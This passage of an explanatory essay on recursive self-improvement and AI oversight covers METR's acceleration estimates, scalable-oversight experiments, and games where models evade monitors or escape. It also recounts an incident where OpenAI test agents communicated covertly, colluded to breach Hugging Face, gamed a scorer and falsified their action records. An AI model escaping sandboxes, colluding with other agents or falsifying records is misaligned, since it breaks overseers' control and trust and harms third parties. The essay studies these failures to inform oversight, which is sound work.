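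3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may be about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra thought this was surprisingly close to her own figure. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

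The match is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends heavily on the second step of the calculation. That step squares the speedup because it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour. Cotra described her own figure as very uncertain.

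Her third step bears on Yudkowsky's number *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. If ideas become harder to find faster than models get better at finding them, progress will slow down again. If better models more than make up for the difficulty, progress will keep accelerating, and Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would then predict superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

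Other doubts concern the measurement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look fast. METR also examined only one company. However, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and some researchers had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

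The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles its rate of progress. In a share-sale filing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

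### When people supply the motive

Good did not explain why a machine would design its successor. Omohundro argued that the machine's own goal would give it a reason. When a company automates its research, its models work on a successor because the company has decided to build one and assigned them the work.

This matters most for AI systems with short, limited tasks, which give a model little reason of its own to train a better one. A company that expects to sell models for years has more reason to build a successor. It can divide the work into thousands of two-hour jobs and assign each to a model whose only goal is to finish that job. Likewise, a factory owner who hopes to stay in business for ten years can tell an AI whose only goal is to fill today's order to write better planning software.

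The company's reasoning resembles the argument for instrumental convergence. A better model helps it earn money, attract researchers and keep up with rivals, so it has reason to build one whatever else it wants to achieve. It may keep building better models even if it believes progress is too fast. In September 2026, while METR was measuring the acceleration at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

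An AI's own motives would still matter in other ways. If only people want a more capable AI, they can stop the work by ending the project, but an AI that wanted a more capable successor for its own purposes might continue in secret. The goals of the models that do the research could also affect what the next model values, especially if people no longer read most of the code. Luisa Rodriguez of the career advice group 80,000 Hours notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

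## Tests of whether people can forecast and constrain stronger systems, 2022 to 2026

If AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, people will have to check systems that understand the work better than their human checkers do. Nobody can yet test this with a superintelligence, so since 2022 researchers have studied smaller versions of the problem, in which a weaker model or person supervises a stronger system or learns from it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, an unplanned test of how well OpenAI could foresee their behaviour.

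Scalable oversight refers to methods for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. In an early experiment, described in the 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult questions and an unreliable chatbot to consult. People with the chatbot did substantially better than either people or the chatbot alone, so a weaker party can get useful help from a system it doesn't fully trust. Bowman and colleagues could measure this only because they had the correct answers, which an owner who asks a superintelligence for a 30-year factory plan would not have.

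### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher answered new questions, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on its answers. This was the student.
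3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out the best it could do. This was the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling the student had closed:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher's answers would also get 60% and recover none of the gap.

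Students beat their teachers in almost every test. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was nearly as strong as they were, but almost nothing when it was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This task is the most relevant to alignment because companies use such predictions to train models to behave as people want.

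A student can outdo its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its original training text, and the teacher's answers mainly show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues improved the results by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method is sensible for a student that is trying to answer correctly, but it would be dangerous for one with other aims, because it rewards the student for trusting its own answers over its teacher's.

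None of the student models was trying to deceive anyone. Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons their test may have been too easy. The students may have had difficulty imitating a small model's errors, whereas a future system will have been trained on enough human behavior to imitate people's errors. The training text also contained many human-level answers to these kinds of questions, but it can't contain many superhuman ones.

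Later theory supports some of these concerns. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors. These limits depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and on what the training rewards. The teacher has to be reasonably accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. If the student is trained too much on the teacher's answers, it also learns the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues had seen this in their experiments when the student was much stronger than the teacher.

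### Asking a weaker judge to settle a debate

In a debate, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who couldn't find a false claim alone might recognize it when an opponent points it out. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about passages that only the debaters could read. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

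These are large gains, but the judges' main disadvantage was that they hadn't read the passage, which the debaters could fix by quoting from it. Quotations may not help a judge who lacks expertise, such as the factory's owner if he or she doesn't understand the physics behind a new machine. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer directly when the judge lacked the text, but results on other tasks were mixed.

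Debate also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to defend whether or not they are true.

### Four games at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows. One model, the Guard, acted as the overseer, and another, Houdini, tried to defeat the oversight. They had many models play both roles against one another and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. They then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

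Researchers expected a model's skill at any game to depend on its general ability in a simple way. Below some level of ability, it can't play at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, its skill rises steadily until it plays as well as the game allows, as anyone who knows the basic strategy does at tic-tac-toe. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern, which means the danger from a smarter opponent depends on how much extra intelligence can improve play in a given game.

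The table gives their estimates for a Houdini with a general rating 400 points above the Guard's. The estimates assume the Guard can work through intermediate models when that helps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify the killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
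| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a written simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the other games, but a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, while a player who acted at random in the other games would almost never win. More encouragingly, stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and stronger judges were better at finding the truth.

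The estimates come from lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to the results, not from direct counts of wins and losses. This matters most in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of the games they actually played against the weakest Guards. The low estimate reflects how steeply Houdini's skill rose with general ability. That skill rose because stronger models were more likely to write a faulty program that worked as intended, not because they were better at disguising the fault.

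The wargames were further from reality. Another language model decided what happened in each game, and it introduced the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of them. A model that can describe an escape convincingly may be unable to carry one out. The model trying to escape was also playing a role the researchers had assigned, so its success rate doesn't measure how often a model would choose to escape.

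### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may be able to narrow the gap with a stronger system by learning from it. Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker network could learn. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that involved these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's answers to other such positions. All four did better on a new set afterward than they had on the first.

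With only four players, ordinary practice may explain part of the result, but it suggests that some of what looks unpredictable in a stronger player is knowledge that experts can learn. However, AlphaZero wasn't concealing anything, the players knew the rules of chess, and the researchers could check each answer against AlphaZero's own. A factory owner could use the same approach to learn why an AI chooses a certain production schedule, but would need another way to tell whether the schedule is good.

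### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In the Hugging Face incident, no researcher played the supervisor and the AI had no script to follow. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could find and use weaknesses in software. The unreleased model was responsible for much of what followed. According to its *Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be separate from the internet and the company's internal systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone.

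Three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did instead. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

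OpenAI discovered the attack through an exchange with Hugging Face, not by watching its agents carry it out. Hugging Face was the first to announce an intrusion, which it attributed to a system of AI agents running on an unknown model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile noticed unexpected behaviour and was investigating it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because somebody had used them in the attack.

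There had been warnings. In early May, an agent in a training run found that it could leave files in a software store that other agents also used. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing, and more agents began to read and write messages. By 4 July their activity had overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used. Four days later, agents in the new tests started another message board.

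Training may have made the models more likely to break into other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some models had received rewards after using unintended methods when their normal tools were missing or broken. Those rewards could have taught the models to get around obstacles, even if no one wanted them to break into other systems.

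### The agents' aim

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers to their test, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. The investigators judged the obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers, to be mostly wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave that explanation in July, and Cotra, one of the three investigators, also believed it when she began.

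The agents were mistaken about the scorer, which didn't make the check they were worried about. An observer who knew their goal and everything about the test would therefore also have needed to know about this mistake to predict that they would attack another company. Yudkowsky had the same difficulty in chess, where predicting a player's exact moves would involve predicting the player's errors.

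Cotra (2026) listed five things she had got wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*:

- Scale: She expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or a few working together.
- Communication: She thought reports of agents leaving notes might refer to something routine, such as summaries of their own earlier work.
- Aim: She thought they were after the answers.
- Cooperation: She hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others.
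- Concealment: She hadn't expected elaborate efforts to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications, apparently as experiments.

This list is unusually good evidence about people's foresight, because Cotra studies such risks professionally and wrote down her errors. It is also stronger evidence against foresight than a failed forecast would be, because she held these beliefs after the attack had happened and OpenAI had announced it. But she is one person, and she relied on brief public accounts.

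The investigators could not read all the records in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it". Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expected that to change. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, someone could compare the student's work with the correct answers, but these investigators had to either trust the stronger model or leave most of the records unread.

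### Was the outcome predictable?

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called the hack "exactly what has been predicted", though on more levels at once than he had been considering. People had warned for years that an AI might get round a barrier if doing so helped it reach its goal, as Omohundro argued in 2008. There was recent evidence too. According to The Decoder, METR had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents at major companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to cover their tracks.

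Someone who knew all this in early July could reasonably have forecast that agents given impossible tasks would try to get a passing score in some unintended way. The events in May would also have given them reason to expect the agents to communicate, but they would have had no good basis for predicting the target, the number of agents or the reason for the attack.

The forecast that "some agents will cheat" is of limited use because it covers both a changed test file and a break-in at another company, which require very different precautions. Warnings without a date or probability are also easy to match to events afterwards. Calculating a rate from the 44 incidents would require knowing how many times agents behaved as intended.

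The incident also differs from Yudkowsky's game against Kasparov, in which the safe prediction was that the stronger player would win. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had learned little from Hugging Face about the scorer and hadn't found a way to alter their past records, so predicting what they would attempt was more reliable than predicting that they would succeed.

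A working sandbox would have protected Hugging Face without OpenAI having to predict any of this. A sandbox, like the bank that refuses payments above $1,000, is supposed to prevent a whole class of results, whatever the AI intends. This one failed because it shared a software store with other systems, and the store had a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. A commenter on Cotra's post asked why the company hadn't used a machine with no connections at all. That's a fair question, but agents that need to download software would then have been harder to test. The technical report claims that the monitoring OpenAI uses for its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the failure is stronger evidence that leaving a known safeguard off is dangerous than that no safeguard could be designed.

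In the Harvard Gazette, Zittrain distinguished "vertical" uncertainty, about how later systems will differ from those that built them, from "horizontal" uncertainty, about what happens when systems communicate. Testing one model by itself before release can't resolve horizontal uncertainty. The factory's AI planner might pass every test and still behave differently once it can exchange messages with the supplier's AI.

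### Checking one small step at a time

Many researchers hope to supervise a vastly smarter system in steps rather than directly. People would check a system slightly more capable than they are, that system would help check another slightly more capable than itself, and so on.

Burns and colleagues tried this by inserting two models of intermediate size between the weakest teacher and the strongest student. It clearly helped on chess puzzles, the task with the most definite right answers. It helped only slightly on language questions, and not at all in predicting people's preferences, the task closest to alignment. This pattern makes sense because a larger gap between teacher and student did the most harm on chess.

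Engels and colleagues worked out when intermediate steps should help. Suppose that a Guard has a head start of *h* rating points over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that both sides' skill at the game rises by one point for each point of general ability. The target is *G* points above the first Guard, and *n* equal steps lead up to it. If every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is

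P = [ 1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − h)/400)) ]^n

More steps make each one easier but add another chance to fail. The table works this out for three cases.

| Guard's head start | Gap to the target | One step | Two steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1,000 points | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 200 points | 500 points | 15% | 18% | 8% |
| None | 500 points | 5% | 4% | 0.3% |

When the task strongly favours the overseer, intermediate steps raise the chance of success from even to nearly certain. With the 200-point head start, two steps raise it slightly but six lower it, and with no head start, every added step lowers it. Adding steps can't create an advantage for the overseer, so step-by-step supervision needs tasks on which checking is much easier than cheating, such as verifying that two numbers multiply to a third.

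### Ten handovers

The same multiplication applies to goals. Suppose the factory's AI builds a successor, which builds another, until there have been ten handovers, and each has a 95% chance of preserving the goal. The chance that the last system still has the original goal is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each handover independently has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe falls below half after 14 handovers. For a 95% chance that all of ten handovers are safe, each would have to be about 99.5% safe.

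This calculation treats the risk at each handover as separate and constant. Neither assumption is secure, and changing them makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| Each has a separate 5% risk | 60% |
| One flaw, with a 5% chance of existing, would spoil every handover | 95% |
| Each has a 5% risk, but no two ever fail together | 50% |
| The risk rises by one percentage point each time, from 5% to 14% | 37% |
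| The risk halves each time | 90% |
| People notice and undo half of all failures | 78% |

A shared flaw is quite likely, because each overseer will probably learn from similar data and use similar tests. A shared flaw gives the highest figure in the table, since the handovers then all succeed or all fail, and the risk is taken only once. But it also removes most of the benefit of repeated checks. If all ten overseers have the same blind spot, the tenth check adds nothing to the first, and an owner who sees ten passes in a row will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

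Whether the risk rises or falls matters more. It would rise if successors became harder to understand faster than overseers improved, and fall if each generation got better at alignment research, as supporters of automating that research hope. The games run by Engels and colleagues can't settle this because they tested only single steps, and the researchers warn that dependence between steps could either compound errors or reduce them. No one has measured the 95% either, and in three of the four games the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap was under 14%.

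The pace of replacement matters as well. If every handover has the same risk *p* of permanent failure, and a new one comes every τ months, the chance of keeping control falls to half after

ln(½) / ln(1 − p) × τ months

If each handover carries an independent 5% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 13.5 handovers. That takes more than 13 years at one handover a year, but little more than a year at one a month. Slowing down would therefore delay that point even if it made no single handover safer, and it might also give people a better chance to notice and undo a failure.

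### Safety cases

A company could also have to justify each step before taking it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four arguments that an AI developer might use:

- Inability: The system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
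- Control: It might be capable, but barriers and monitoring would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: It could get past the barriers but wouldn't cause harm.
- Deference: Trustworthy AI advisers, more capable than people, judge it to be safe.

The argument from inability, that a system is not capable of serious harm, doesn't require knowing the system's goals, but it stops working as systems become more capable. Deference, which means relying on the judgment of AI advisers, would apply to the most powerful systems, and it is only as sound as the earlier argument that the advisers are trustworthy. A safety case can therefore depend, as step-by-step supervision does, on trusting each system to help assess the next.

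A safety case covers one system in one setting rather than all programs, so the undecidability theorems don't rule it out. Its main benefit may be that people have to write down their assumptions. A safety case for OpenAI's tests would have had to include the claim that agents couldn't communicate or leave the sandbox. The notes that agents left in May, two months before the attack, contradicted the part about communication. The safety case would have helped only if somebody had been responsible for stopping the tests when such evidence appeared.

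Other industries set numerical safety standards. Engels and colleagues cite American requirements of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damage to a reactor's core. No estimate for AI oversight is nearly as precise. Aviation regulators can also learn from decades of flights, and the parts they inspect do not try to evade inspection, as an AI might.

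### Would constraints fail in ways nobody can list?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect constraints on a superintelligence to fail, and don't think anyone can list the ways in advance. This follows from Vinge's principle if the constraints work by blocking particular plans, since people can't block a plan they can't think of. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) points to one such failure in the book's fictional scenario, where the AI's thoughts come to differ in content from human ones, as the language of science differs from that of folk theory. Monitoring for bad thoughts then misses them even if the AI hides nothing.

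The July incident at OpenAI fits the pattern on a small scale. The company repaired one flaw, and the agents used another. But the agents weren't superintelligent, and people who looked into the incident understood everything the agents had done. The flaws were ordinary, and a skilled human attacker might have found them. The incident is good evidence that removing one route leaves the motive intact, but weak evidence that no set of constraints could work.

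Zittrain reported a sceptic's objection to such warnings, which is that nobody can rebut a problem defined as one that can't be defined. This is a strong objection to warnings that only appeal to unknown dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they make a definite prediction, that the constraints will fail, and leave open only how. Their prediction would lose support if stronger and stronger systems kept failing to get past the same few general limits. But to collect this evidence, an owner might have to keep building more capable systems, and the limits could fail on the last one.

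Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, doubts that anyone is yet in a position to forecast the result. In October 2026 he attended an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where his group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that people were imagining different outcomes, which he sorted into three levels:

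1. The AI is a far more capable version of today's systems and still acts mostly through computers.
2. It acts independently in the physical world, perhaps with its own factories and robots, but reasons in terms that people can understand.
3. It understands the world in a way that people can't follow, even if it wants to explain itself.

At the third level, people could no more give a useful opinion than a dog could on whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Some people reply that human understanding is universal, so people could understand anything given enough time. Conitzer is unsure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can understand intuitively. The grandmasters learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, which is mild evidence that human understanding is universal, but those concepts are far from the third level.

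He notes that Anthropic, in its account of self-improvement, seems to expect something much less strange, with everyday life still limited by things that intelligence can't speed up, such as learning what a drug does over decades of use. He doesn't know how to show which level is likely, and he doubts that many people have tried.

This uncertainty affects the decision to build a self-improving AI. In Conitzer's simplest model, two developers each gain 1 from building one, and each project does expected damage *r* to both of them. Building therefore changes a developer's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. Each developer gets 1 − 2*r* if both build and 0 if neither does.

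- At *r* = 1/4, both should build, and both gain 1/2.
- At *r* = 3/4, each does better by building, but both end up losing 1/2. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- At *r* = 3/2, neither should build, even if the other does.

The last case changes if a single project would already do all the damage, because a developer whose rival is building may as well build too, although both would be better off if neither did. People who disagree about whether to race may therefore disagree more about *r* than about strategy, and none of the oversight experiments provides a value for *r*.

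Conitzer is also sceptical about handing alignment research to AI. If people stop taking part, their last piece of alignment work is the AI they put in charge of the research, and they have to get it right without knowing which outcome they are preparing for. He would accept help from AI, and thinks an automated process is better than none if somebody goes ahead anyway. His argument is weaker against a process in which people still approve each step, but he expects speed and complexity to make their approval less and less meaningful. A judge who sees only that a computer has labelled a defendant "high-risk" may rarely overrule it, and people approving alignment research may lack even the judge's basic understanding of what is being assessed.

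He would like a clearer picture of the possible outcomes before anyone begins. That condition is hard to meet, since people may be unable to describe a third-level outcome at all. Even without that picture, a developer can repair its sandbox, keep its monitoring on and stop when agents do something it had assumed they couldn't, whichever level of outcome it expects.
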